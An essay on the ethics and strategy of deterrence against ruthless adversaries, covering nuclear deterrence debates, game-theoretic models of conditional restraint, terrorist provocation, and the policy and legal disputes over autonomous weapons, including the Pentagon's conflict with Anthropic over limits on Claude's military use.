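Anthony Kenny (1985), in *The Logic of Deterrence*, asks whether any use of nuclear weapons is both justified and extensive enough to support the threat. He points out that defenders of deterrence do not claim that marginal uses would be enough. Both Kenny and Kavka suspected that every limited threat had an ultimate one behind it, to destroy the enemy's cities if the enemy destroyed one's own. Lewis replies that no one could recognise an all-out attack while it was happening, so even in one the retaliators would still hope to achieve something.

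This explains how decent officers might hold their posts without wanting revenge, but it does less to show that they would be right to fire. A counterattack that merely might help would fail Cassam's requirement that success be likely, and it could kill millions. Lewis accepts the gamble because he thinks consequences should decide when the stakes are extreme. Someone who sets a higher standard for killing innocent people will still see the intention Lewis describes as an intention to do wrong.

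### Giving up the threat along with the act

In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez keep the wrongful intentions principle and conclude that nuclear deterrence is unjustifiable. They still take the danger seriously. The New York Review of Books quotes their view that common morality "requires the West to oppose the Soviets" and also forbids intending to kill innocents. According to Crisis Magazine's *Just Say No*, a hostile review, they accept that deterrence helped prevent a war.

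Grisez had explained the reasoning in a lecture, *Radical Thoughts on Nuclear Deterrence*. A robber who is prepared to shoot if his victim resists has a murderous will, even if he hopes that the gun will be enough. A nation that will kill millions if its enemy attacks is in the same position, because making the killing conditional does not remove the willingness to kill. Grisez expected the Soviet Union to reduce a disarmed West to "puppet status", but he still thought the United States should dismantle its deterrent at once. On his view, no degree of ruthlessness in an enemy could justify the threat, because a nation that matches its enemy's murderous intentions gives up its moral case against that enemy.

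McMahan also opposed nuclear deterrence, but he thought this argument against it was bad. If the ban on the intention is not absolute, a large enough benefit can outweigh it, and the argument becomes one about consequences. If the ban is absolute, keeping the peace for decades with a threat is as wrong as destroying cities. An absolutist may answer that destroying the cities would have worse results and reveal a more wicked character. McMahan accepted this but still found it absurd to call the two acts equally wrong in themselves.

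He adds that the argument's supporters seldom act as if they believed it. The American bishops said it was wrong to intend to kill the innocent as part of a strategy of deterrence, then gave deterrence "a strictly conditioned moral acceptance" and declined to call for unilateral disarmament. This criticism of the bishops is fair, but it does not apply to Grisez, who drew the conclusion they avoided. In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality, and Realism/A Fighting Chance*, James Turner Johnson, a historian of just war thought, instead attacks one of the argument's premises. He accuses the three philosophers of mistaking a historical and contingent principle for an absolute one.

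A large organisation can hardly make a threat of this kind without training some people to carry it out. A president might keep the threat but avoid the intention by secretly resolving never to fire, and Grisez thought that Ronald Reagan perhaps had. But McMahan points out that the officers below the president must be willing to fire when ordered. If everyone were bluffing, the enemy would soon find out. A democratic politician also could not campaign on a promise to bluff.

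### Rulers who do not mind losing their people

Both sides in this debate mostly assume that the threat will work, and Kavka's second condition requires that it very probably will. A threat to kill a ruler's subjects may not meet that condition if he does not care how many of them die, and then the argument for threatening them does not apply.

We can adapt the earlier test to threats. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a ruler will invade the small country and kill 10,000 people. The country sincerely threatens to respond by destroying his capital, which would kill 10,000 innocent people. At the same weighting of five to one, their deaths count as 50,000. If the ruler cares about the capital's people, the threat might cut the chance of an invasion to 1 per cent. The expected benefit is then 49 per cent of 10,000, or 4,900, and the expected harm from retaliation is 1 per cent of 50,000,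 or 500. If he is nearly indifferent to them, the threat might cut the chance only to 45 per cent. The expected benefit then falls to 500 and the expected harm rises to 22,500.

A defender's chance of success therefore matters even more for a sincere threat than for an act. A threat that fails to deter prevents nothing and also commits the defender to the killing. Threatening a second city might help against a ruler who cares a little, though not against one who is wholly indifferent. That possibility is the strongest argument for making threats more terrible as enemies become more callous. But adding the second city also doubles the harm that follows if the threat fails.

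American planners faced a version of this problem. In the 1960s they had measured deterrence by how much of the Soviet population and industry they could destroy. By the 1970s some doubted that this threat would deter a leadership whose predecessors had sacrificed millions of their own people. American war plans had always included military targets, but in July 1980 President Jimmy Carter signed Presidential Directive 59, which put more emphasis on targeting what planners believed Soviet leaders valued most: their political control, their armed forces and the industry that supplied them. A practical drawback was that killing the leaders might leave nobody able to end the war.

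The change fits the success test as strategy, because a dictator who can bear losing a city may not be able to bear losing his secret police. American officials also told the bishops that it was not US policy to target Soviet civilians "as such". The bishops were not satisfied, partly because the plans identified 60 military targets in Moscow alone, and striking them would kill the city's people even if the planners did not intend it.

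The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had written that retaliation should be "focused on Soviet values", and Grisez took "values" in its technical sense, meaning people and property as opposed to military forces. But he argued that even if every warhead were aimed at a military target, civilian deaths would be part of the harm that made the threat effective, and so part of what the nation chose.

That argument works only if the leaders would mind those deaths. If they care only about their own power, dead civilians add nothing to the threat, and a planner could want every civilian safely out of Moscow without weakening it. The charge that the defender intends to kill innocents is therefore weakest when the ruler is most callous. The proportionality objection is just as strong, because the same number of people would die. Aiming at what a ruler values answers both objections only if the defender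 can destroy it without killing many others. For example, the small country might threaten to sink the tribute-taker's war fleet in harbour. It may be entitled to carry out that threat, and if so, there is no paradox in making it.

### Scruples the enemy can see

A defender's conscience can also make its threats hard to believe. Strategists call it self-deterrence when a government holds back because it fears consequences other than those its adversary threatens. Michaels (2024) recounts in *Rethinking the Relevance of Self-Deterrence* that Richard Ned Lebow included a policy's moral and psychological costs among these consequences, and that Scott Sagan included pressure from allies and public opinion. An adversary who knows that a government faces such pressures will discount its threats.

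Making the threat more terrible can make it less effective. Suppose the small country threatens to sink the fleet, and the invader thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it will. If he counts losing the fleet as a loss of 100, his expected loss is 90. He might count the destruction of his capital as a loss of 1,000, but if he thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that such a scrupulous country would do it, his expected loss is 50.

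However, a ruthless enemy may misjudge the defender's scruples. Grisez considers the suggestion that a nation could keep nuclear weapons as a deterrent without intending to use them immorally, because an unprincipled adversary would assume that everyone else was unprincipled too. He thinks the suggestion came too late for the United States, which had already made an explicit threat. Lewis notes that an enemy cannot be sure a country won't do worse in anger than it had planned.

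Ruthless governments can also deter themselves, and the fears that restrain them may have nothing to do with the lives of their victims or subjects. Germany did not use poison gas against Poland in 1939 or Norway in 1940, although neither had much prospect of retaliating in kind. Churchill did not publicly promise to answer gas attacks on Russia with gas until May 1942. Michaels thinks that German fears of alienating foreign opinion and opening the way to wider gas warfare explain this restraint at least as well as a lack of military advantage or Hitler's bad memories of the First World War. The regime later murdered people in gas chambers, so it had no general objection to killing with gas.

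### The failure to deter Hamas

Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 has become a test case for these ideas. Elli Lieberman (2025), in *Why Deterrence Failed on October 7, 2023*, published by Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, argues that Hamas did not believe Israel would accept the losses of a ground war. Israel had relied mainly on air strikes and killing commanders in its campaigns of 2008–2009, 2012, 2014 and 2021. It shelved plans to seize Rafah or Gaza City because it feared heavy Israeli casualties and losing foreign support if many civilians in Gaza died. The Iron Dome missile defence system, which intercepted about 90 per cent of rockets in 2021, made each round of fighting tolerable and so weakened the case for invading. According to Lieberman, Hamas expected another round of bombing and then a ceasefire.

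He also argues that pressure on Gaza's civilians did not sway Hamas. Israel hoped that civilian suffering would make Hamas's leaders choose governing over fighting, but the population had little left to lose, and Hamas had taught people to value sacrifice. This is roughly what one would expect from the argument about callous rulers.

Lieberman proposes a decisive ground campaign, followed by withdrawal before the war turns into an occupation. He credits Israel's 1956 victory over Egypt with eleven years of deterrence, and its 2006 war against Hezbollah with seventeen. After the 2006 war, Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said he would not have ordered the raid that started it if he had known what would follow. Abu Marzouk's similar remark about 7 October gives Lieberman some support, though leaders who regret a disaster might not have listened to a clearer warning beforehand.

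The history fits the theory less neatly than he suggests. He writes that Israel did not use ground troops in 2014, but Israeli forces fought inside Gaza for nearly three weeks that summer, and more than 60 soldiers died in the war. The troops were mainly destroying tunnels near the border, so he could reply that the operation was too limited to count. But if he can explain every failure by saying that the invasion was too small or lasted too long, it is hard to see what evidence would count against the theory.

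It is also unclear whether a more credible threat would have stopped Hamas. Specialists Lieberman cites disagree about what Yahya Sinwar, Hamas's leader in Gaza, wanted. He may have hoped to derail talks between Israel and Saudi Arabia, to free prisoners, or to draw Hezbollah and Iran into a long war that would destroy Israel. Lieberman accepts that Israel could not have deterred him from pursuing religious aims. An enemy who expects an invasion to bring him allies may even welcome the threat of one.

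If Lieberman is right, Israel's reluctance to risk its own soldiers did much to weaken its deterrence. Israel could have overcome that reluctance without threatening civilians, although he also thinks its warnings before air strikes reduced the useful fear that it might "go crazy". He adds that a large force on the border could have prevented Hamas from overrunning the area so quickly. Israel would clearly have been entitled to use those troops against the attackers, and they could have protected the border towns even if Hamas had believed none of Israel's threats.

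## When conditional restraint changes an adversary's behaviour

Loosening a restraint often protects nobody directly, whereas troops on a border protect the towns behind them whatever the enemy expects. A defender who loosens a restraint therefore usually hopes that the adversary will foresee it and behave better. For example, a small country might promise to lay no mines in a border river as long as its neighbour lays none. The promise deters the neighbour only if it would mind having both sides' mines in the river, and a ruthless neighbour may not mind much.

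### The river as a repeated game

Game theorists study such undertakings with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to keep a restraint or break it. Suppose each round is a month on the river. If neither country lays mines, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one lays them, it controls the river and gets 5, while the other gets 0. If both do, each gets 1. In any single month, a country does better by laying mines whatever the other does, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other lays none and 1 instead of 0 if the other lays them. But if both follow this reasoning, each gets 1 instead of 3.

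Repetition can change the result, because a violation this month may lead to retaliation in later months. How much the prospect of retaliation matters depends on the discount factor, *δ*, the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one. A player may give the next round less weight out of impatience or because there may not be one. *Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter that applies the same payoffs to two firms bidding for city contracts, treats *δ* as the chance of another round. The game then lasts 1/(1 − *δ*) rounds on average.

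Suppose the small country announces that after a single violation it will lay mines for ever. A neighbour who keeps the restraint gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − *δ*) in total. A neighbour who breaks it gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Multiplying both totals by 1 − *δ* shows that he does at least as well by keeping the restraint if

3 ≥ 5(1 − *δ*) + *δ*,

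which simplifies to *δ* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.25, breaking the restraint is worth an average of 4 a round, so he breaks it. With a discount factor of 0.75 it is worth only 2.

This retaliation can still serve a purpose after deterrence has failed, unlike destroying a city. If the neighbour is going to lay mines every month, the small country gets a payoff of 1 by doing the same and 0 by abstaining.

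### Adversaries who mind less

A more ruthless ruler cares less about the bargemen he would lose in a river mined by both sides. If he values mutual ruthlessness at 2.5 instead of 1, the threat deters him only when his discount factor is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.5) = 0.8. If he values it at 3, the required discount factor rises to 1, so the threat fails if he discounts the future at all.

| Adversary's payoff from mutual ruthlessness | Discount factor needed | Average number of rounds this implies |
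|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 | 21 |
| 3 or more | none below 1 | no number is enough |

The most ruthless adversaries are therefore the hardest to deter by threatening to loosen restraints, at least when the loosening would harm people they do not care about. The threat can also fail against a fairly gentle ruler who expects to lose power within weeks. He discounts the future heavily, and he may lay mines because he expects to be gone before the retaliation.

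Frank Zagare makes the same point in *Perfect Deterrence Theory*. He calls a threat credible if the defender would rather carry it out than give way, and capable if the target prefers the status quo to the conflict that would follow. In one of his examples, a challenger decides whether to make a demand, the defender decides whether to resist, and the challenger then decides whether to hold firm. This challenger prefers conflict to the status quo, so he makes his demand knowing that the defender will resist. Deterrence fails because the threat, though entirely credible, is not capable. A ruler who values mutual ruthlessness at more than 3 is in the same position.

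Zagare criticises earlier deterrence theorists for paying too little attention to how much the adversary values the status quo. Suppose the small country on the river offers a share of the tolls to the ruler who values mutual ruthlessness at 2.5, which raises the value he places on mutual restraint from 3 to 4. The discount factor he needs to sustain restraint then falls from 0.8 to 0.4. If better minesweepers instead cut his payoff from exploiting the country from 5 to 4, it falls from 0.8 to 0.67. Neither measure requires a threat. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, accepts that benefits can deter an adversary, but warns that regular payments may strengthen him for the attack they were supposed to prevent.

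The small country might instead look for a threat that the ruler does mind, such as sinking his fleet. Zagare thinks that a threat deters only if it would do a minimum amount of harm, and that harm above a maximum adds no further deterrence. He favours threatening just enough harm to deter.

### When loosening deters nobody

Some adversaries will break the restraint every month whatever the defender does. Against such a neighbour, loosening still leaves the small country better off by 1 per round, because mutual ruthlessness harms it less than being exploited does. If nobody else suffers, that is reason enough to loosen.

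But mines drift, so suppose that each month of the small country's mining does 1.5 in harm to fishermen in a third country. If their losses count equally with the small country's own, loosening does 0.5 more harm than good every month, however long the conflict lasts. It does more harm than good whenever the monthly harm to third parties is above 1. If harm the country does counts five times as much as harm it fails to prevent, as in the earlier test for killing innocent people, that threshold falls to 0.2.

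Harm to third parties can also make the original threat less believable. If the small country cares about the fishermen, mining the river is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 to it, which is worse than the 0 it gets by putting up with exploitation. A neighbour who knows this will expect no retaliation. So threatening to drop a restraint works poorly when the restraint mainly protects outsiders. The country would do better to threaten to withdraw something only the violator would lose, such as his patrol boats' right to refuel in its harbours.

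### Mistakes and forgiveness

Permanent retaliation also works badly when people make mistakes. An old mine may break loose from its chain, or a captain who has hit a rock may report a mine. If each country accidentally breaks the restraint in 1 per cent of rounds, the first accident will happen after about 50 rounds on average. Permanent retaliation then ends cooperation for good, although neither government wanted that.

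Tit-for-tat is a milder rule, under which a player keeps the restraint in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It became famous by winning two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980, using the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the original programs and reran the second tournament 25,000 times, and tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the reruns. But when they gave every move a 1 per cent chance of being reversed, average cooperation fell from 75 per cent to 65 per cent, and tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten.

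Tit-for-tat's weakness is that one accidental violation starts a cycle of retaliation. If two players both use it and one breaks the restraint by mistake, the other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates in the round after, and they keep alternating. Each averages a payoff of 2.5 per round instead of 3, until another mistake either restores mutual restraint or leaves both of them violating it in every round. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) finds that high error rates progressively undo the benefits of repeated dealings.

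*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) describes three remedies for noise. A generous player leaves some violations unpunished. A contrite player does not retaliate when punished for its own mistakes. A player following the Pavlov rule changes its move whenever its last payoff was low.

Generosity has to be limited because an adversary can exploit it. Suppose the small country overlooks a fraction *g* of violations and the relationship is long enough to ignore discounting. An ordinary neighbour could lay mines whenever the country keeps the restraint and behave well whenever it retaliates. He would average 5/(2 − *g*) a round, which exceeds the 3 he gets from steady restraint if *g* is more than one-third. A neighbour who values mutual ruthlessness at 2.5 does better than steady restraint by violating in every round if *g* is more than one-fifth.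 For one who values it at 3, the same is true if *g* is above zero.

So a defender has some reason to answer violations more often when the adversary is more ruthless, but this argument gives no reason to loosen any restraint before the adversary has broken one.

People seem to forgive when forgiving benefits them. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 volunteers play a game for money in a Harvard laboratory. In most versions of the game, the computer reversed one move in eight, and players saw what their partner had done but not what he had intended. Where the payoffs made sustained cooperation possible, players kept cooperating after a partner's first violation 63 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with 13 to 42 per cent in comparable games without errors. The lenient players also earned more than the uncooperative ones. But in a version where a player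 gave up 2 points to give the other 3, cooperation was not worth sustaining, and those who always violated did best.

Computer tournaments provide less support for forgiveness. Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, ran 45,686 tournaments using strategies drawn from a pool of 195. Among tournaments in which errors reversed fewer than half of all moves, the strategy that never forgives a violation had the fourth-best typical ranking. The very high error rates they included partly explain that result. When a quarter of all moves are accidents, violations and apologies are both weak evidence of the other player's intentions. Most governments have better evidence about whether a neighbour meant to lay a mine, though they may still be wrong.

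### Conduct and presumed character

Suppose that the small country's patrols detect 90 per cent of violations, but also falsely report one in 5 per cent of the months without any. If the neighbour lays mines in 20 months out of 1,000, the patrols will make 18 true accusations and 49 false ones, so nearly three-quarters will be false. If it lays mines in half of all months, about 95 per cent of the accusations will be true. A single accusation is therefore weak evidence against a neighbour with a good record, but a long run of accusations is strong evidence against any neighbour.

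*Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Hutter, 2023) builds a strategy on this principle. The strategy starts with a form of tit-for-tat that forgives unprovoked violations unless they are clearly more frequent than errors can explain. Meanwhile it models the opponent's behaviour, and then adapts to it. It outperformed earlier tournament champions at error rates from 0 to 10 per cent. Otto Borufsen's entry to Axelrod's second tournament used a cruder version of the idea, checking every 25 moves how often its opponent had cooperated. It did better than tit-for-tat in Knight and colleagues' reruns with errors.

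Governments often predict a rival's behaviour from the character of its regime instead. In *Deterrence*, S. M. Amadae (2015) thinks that the prisoner's dilemma encouraged American strategists to do this in the Cold War. Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped bring game theory into nuclear strategy, began by assuming that both superpowers wanted to coexist, but he modelled their rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma because neither could be sure what the other intended. Amadae objects that each player in that game would most like to exploit the other. A government that plans on this basis adopts that preference in the name of self-defence, while assuming that its rival is greedy and can see that the government itself is peaceful.

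The objection matters because a frightened neighbour can look just like a predatory one. Suppose exploiting the small country is worth only 2 to the neighbour, less than the 3 he gets from mutual restraint. He does not want to lay mines first, but he would rather lay them than be the only one without them. On these payoffs, he will keep the restraint if he thinks the small country is at least 50 per cent likely to keep it too. If the small country presumes he is a predator and mines the river, he will mine it as well, and the country will wrongly take this as proof that he was a predator.

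Amadae's criticism does not show that adversaries are generally peaceful, and some are clearly not. A defender who cannot tell which kind it faces can still begin with restraint and respond to what happens. Suppose the neighbour either always violates the restraint or reciprocates, keeping it until the small country breaks it and then violating it in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.8, starting with restraint gives the country a total payoff of 15 against a reciprocator and 4 against a violator. Starting with mines gives it 9 and 5, respectively. Restraint is therefore the better start if the chance that the neighbour will reciprocate is more than one in seven. This reasoning fails if the first violation could destroy the country, since it would then have no later rounds in which to respond.

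Zagare also recommends cooperating on condition that the other side does. He cites Paul Huth's 1988 finding that governments protecting an ally were more likely to deter an attack when they matched the adversary's military moves and negotiated firmly but flexibly. Some of that success may have come from adversaries who were easier to deter.

### Adversaries who want the defender to loosen

A threat to loosen a restraint can deter an adversary only if the adversary wants the defender to keep it, and terrorists who hope for an overreaction do not. For example, if a rebel group values mutual ruthlessness at 4 and mutual restraint at 3, a promise to answer its attacks with ruthlessness offers it the outcome it prefers.

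Kydd and Walter explain in *The Strategies of Terrorism* that a terrorist group tries to provoke the government into hurting the people the group claims to represent, because its aims are usually more radical than theirs. If the government hits whole neighbourhoods when it could have targeted the attackers, moderates learn how little it cares about them. For years Spain responded to attacks by the Basque separatist group ETA by repressing the Basque community, which turned many Basques against the government, including some who disapproved of the attacks.

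Kydd and Walter argue that provocation works best against governments capable of "middling levels of brutality". A government willing to commit genocide would destroy the terrorist group's supporters, and one incapable of indiscriminate punishment cannot be provoked into it. A defender known to be restrained but ready to loosen its restraints is thus an attractive target. Democratic leaders may be especially easy to provoke, because voters want to see action and cannot see most of the careful work of infiltrating cells and sharing intelligence.

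Not every atrocity is meant to provoke retaliation. The political scientist David Carter observes in *Provocation and the Strategy of Terrorist and Guerrilla Attacks* (2015) that scholars know little about when violent groups try to provoke a forceful response and when they try to avoid one. Osama bin Laden boasted in 2004 that the American government had been easy to provoke, but that was three years after the September 11 attacks and is weak evidence of what he had planned. Kydd and Walter point out that he also cited American withdrawals as proof that the United States would give up if it suffered enough losses. An adversary who believes this may be encouraged by a lack of response. Arresting or attacking the people responsible avoids both encouraging the group and helping its provocation succeed, because it punishes the group without causing the civilian deaths it wants.

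### Keeping a restraint in reserve

A defender who drops every restraint at once has nothing left to threaten the adversary with. Economists use the term "marginal deterrence" for discouraging someone who has already committed one crime from committing more. If the penalty for robbery is death, the threat of punishment gives a robber no reason to spare a witness.

Suppose the neighbour gains 2 by mining the river and another 2 by poisoning it. The small country can make him lose 6 in all by dropping its own restraints. If it drops them all at the first mine, he loses 6 for mining but nothing more for poisoning. If it drops half when he mines the river and the other half only if he poisons it, he loses 3 and gains 2 at each step. Dropping everything at once deters the first violation more strongly but leaves nothing to deter the second. The more likely the adversary is to commit the first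 violation anyway, the more of its restraints a defender should keep in reserve.

American nuclear planners tried to preserve marginal deterrence even during a nuclear war. Amadae describes a memorandum that President Richard Nixon signed in January 1974. It called for limited nuclear attacks and for "withholds", targets that the United States would spare at first so that it could keep threatening them, including the centres of Soviet political leadership. This could work only if both governments could control a nuclear war once it began, and Amadae doubts that they could.

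Responding in steps also helps against what Slantchev calls salami tactics, in which the adversary makes moves too small to trigger the threatened response. In his imaginary example, the Soviet Union sends military advisers to East Germany, then tanks to train the East Germans, then a division to keep order, until it controls Berlin without ever plainly invading. A country whose only threat is to abandon all restraint will hesitate to carry it out over a few advisers. A smaller threat is easier to believe, and easier to withdraw if the adversary backs down.

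### Restraints that cannot be restored

Tit-for-tat works only if a defender can return to its earlier restraint. A defender can stop seizing ships, but it cannot take back a germ that has spread or a nerve agent design that has been published.

A government can also lose control of a response that it expected to be able to reverse. Slantchev's example is the summer of 1914, when Russia wanted to mobilise enough troops to stop Austria-Hungary from crushing Serbia. Russia could not expand a partial mobilisation into a full one, and a full one threatened Germany. Germany's plans required it to attack Belgium within two days of mobilising. Each government had prepared a response that it could hardly stop or reverse, and each feared what would happen if it waited. Historians disagree about how much these plans contributed to the war, but the plans left very little time to correct a mistake.

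Suppose the small country's mines would make the river unusable for ever, and patrols have reported a violation that one more month of searching would confirm or disprove. With a discount factor of 0.9, the country can expect ten more rounds. If the report is true and the neighbour will never stop, waiting a month loses the country 1. If the report is false, laying mines now gives the country a total of 14 instead of the 30 it could get from continued mutual restraint, a loss of 16. So it should wait unless it is more than about 94 per cent sure that the report is true.

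The country can also decide in advance what happens when information is missing. During the Cold War, American bombers sent out in a crisis flew to points outside Soviet territory and turned back unless they received an explicit order to attack. As Slantchev explains, a failed radio would have brought the bombers home instead of starting a war. A pledge about mines could work the same way, so that the restraint would stay in place if an inspection report were lost or a meeting cancelled.

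If a defender loosens its restraints irreversibly, the adversary also has less incentive to return to restraint. Slantchev repeats the Greek soldier Xenophon's advice to leave an opponent a way out, because the opponent will take it when the fighting goes badly. A neighbour that regrets laying mines may be willing to clear them if the small country will then clear its own, but it has no reason to start if the small country cannot.

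## Autonomous weapons and the fear of a less scrupulous enemy

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human decisions after someone has switched it on. An army may be able to give a drone this ability simply by changing its software. Keeping a person in charge of targeting decisions is a restraint, and for a decade American officials have asked whether it would put them at too great a disadvantage against an enemy who does not keep it.

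### Work and Kendall

In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said the United States would not give machines the right to kill. According to Breaking Defense's *DepSecDef On Boosted Humans & Robot Weapons*, the columnist David Ignatius asked him how the country would counter an enemy willing to do so. Work sidestepped the question and talked about the difference between helping soldiers with sensors and modifying their genes.

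Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* reports that Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, feared other countries would have comparable technology and be "much more ruthless about how they employ it than we are". He had seen an Israeli experiment in which a tank detected incoming fire, turned its turret and aimed at the target, then waited for a soldier to pull the trigger. Automating that last step would take "nothing", he said, and others were going to do it. He said ruthlessness could help them because an army that worries less about killing civilians can decide faster.

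Army leaders objected. Patrick Murphy, the Army's under secretary, said that America's competitors did not share its values but that the Army would not compromise them. General David Perkins doubted that the problem was entirely new, since nobody can call back an artillery shell if a school bus drives into its path. A Pentagon spokesman then said that Kendall had described a possible disadvantage but had not proposed changing policy. Kendall and Murphy could both be right, because a restraint can be a disadvantage and still be worth keeping.

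After leaving office, Work sounded more like Kendall. He told the Center for Public Integrity that people could not keep up with war at machine speed, "so you've got to delegate to machines". But in 2019 he still saw no evidence that the United States would use a weapon that chose its own targets without supervision.

### What American policy allows

Work's 2016 statement was stricter than the Pentagon's written policy, Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The latest published version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Breaking Defense reported that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Senior officials must review most autonomous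 weapons before anyone develops or fields them, though some supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles against very fast or very large attacks are exempt. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers and pointed out that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he wrote that America's competitors were using AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". He gave this as a reason to adopt military AI faster, but did not argue for copying their disregard. The same memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct it. The deadline passed in early September, but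 no revised directive appears to have become public by early December.

Some in Congress want a firmer rule. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

The Pentagon is preparing to use far more unmanned weapons. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes as a response to recent advances in drone warfare and AI targeting. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a 30 November memo, obtained by Vincent, that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The command needs legislation,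 but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act. The command's mission is to build cheap unmanned forces quickly and in large numbers. That mission leaves open how much control people will have over these forces, but a force with many more drones than operators will struggle to have a person approve each attack.

### Two more years of talks

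An effective treaty would remove much of Kendall's worry by binding the enemy too. On 21 November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, agreed to work on possible rules for autonomous weapons by 2028. According to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the agreement does not settle whether any rules will be binding.

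The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that advocacy groups blamed Russia most, and that Russia and the United States both want fewer restrictions on developing such weapons.

If American officials fear a less scrupulous enemy, their opposition to binding rules on autonomous weapons seems odd, because the rules would bind that enemy too. Their opposition makes more sense if they expect the enemy to cheat or expect to win an arms race, though only the first reason concerns the enemy's ruthlessness.

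### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon has also fought a supplier over restrictions on the use of its AI. Anthropic, an American company, sold its AI model Claude to the military under contracts that prohibited its use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

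*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) began with the need to "defeat our autocratic adversaries" and presented Anthropic as an ally in that effort, listing the intelligence and planning work that Claude was already doing. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but said that current AI was not reliable enough to run them and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He also argued that AI could combine records that the government can legally buy, such as people's movements and web browsing, into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. He considered such surveillance incompatible with democratic values.

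The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, told the press that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to DW. But Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the new contract language had made "virtually no progress" on preventing these uses. Common Dreams quotes Parnell as saying that the company's limits could jeopardise critical operations and endanger American soldiers, and that no company should dictate how the military makes operational decisions.

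Trump's June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no "commercial entity or adversary" can disable the AI that soldiers depend on. It also requires them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes this rule as largely seen as a response to the dispute with Anthropic.

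The enemy's scruples have little bearing on either of Anthropic's prohibitions. An unreliable weapon is still unreliable if Russia or China uses a similar one, and Americans keep their privacy rights even when a foreign government spies on its own citizens. Parts of Anthropic's separate safety policy depend on what rival developers do, but its case for these two limits did not. The Pentagon's best argument doesn't depend on the enemy's conduct either. An elected government has a better claim than a supplier to decide when a weapon is reliable enough, and a commander cannot renegotiate a contract during a battle.

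On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continuing to use Claude posed a national security risk under a 2018 procurement law. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel supply chain risk designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes both rulings.

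On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the petition cites the conflict with the California ruling and argues that the majority gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree. The litigation concerns the government's power over its suppliers, so it will not decide whether weapons may select and kill people autonomously.

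### When the enemy is too fast

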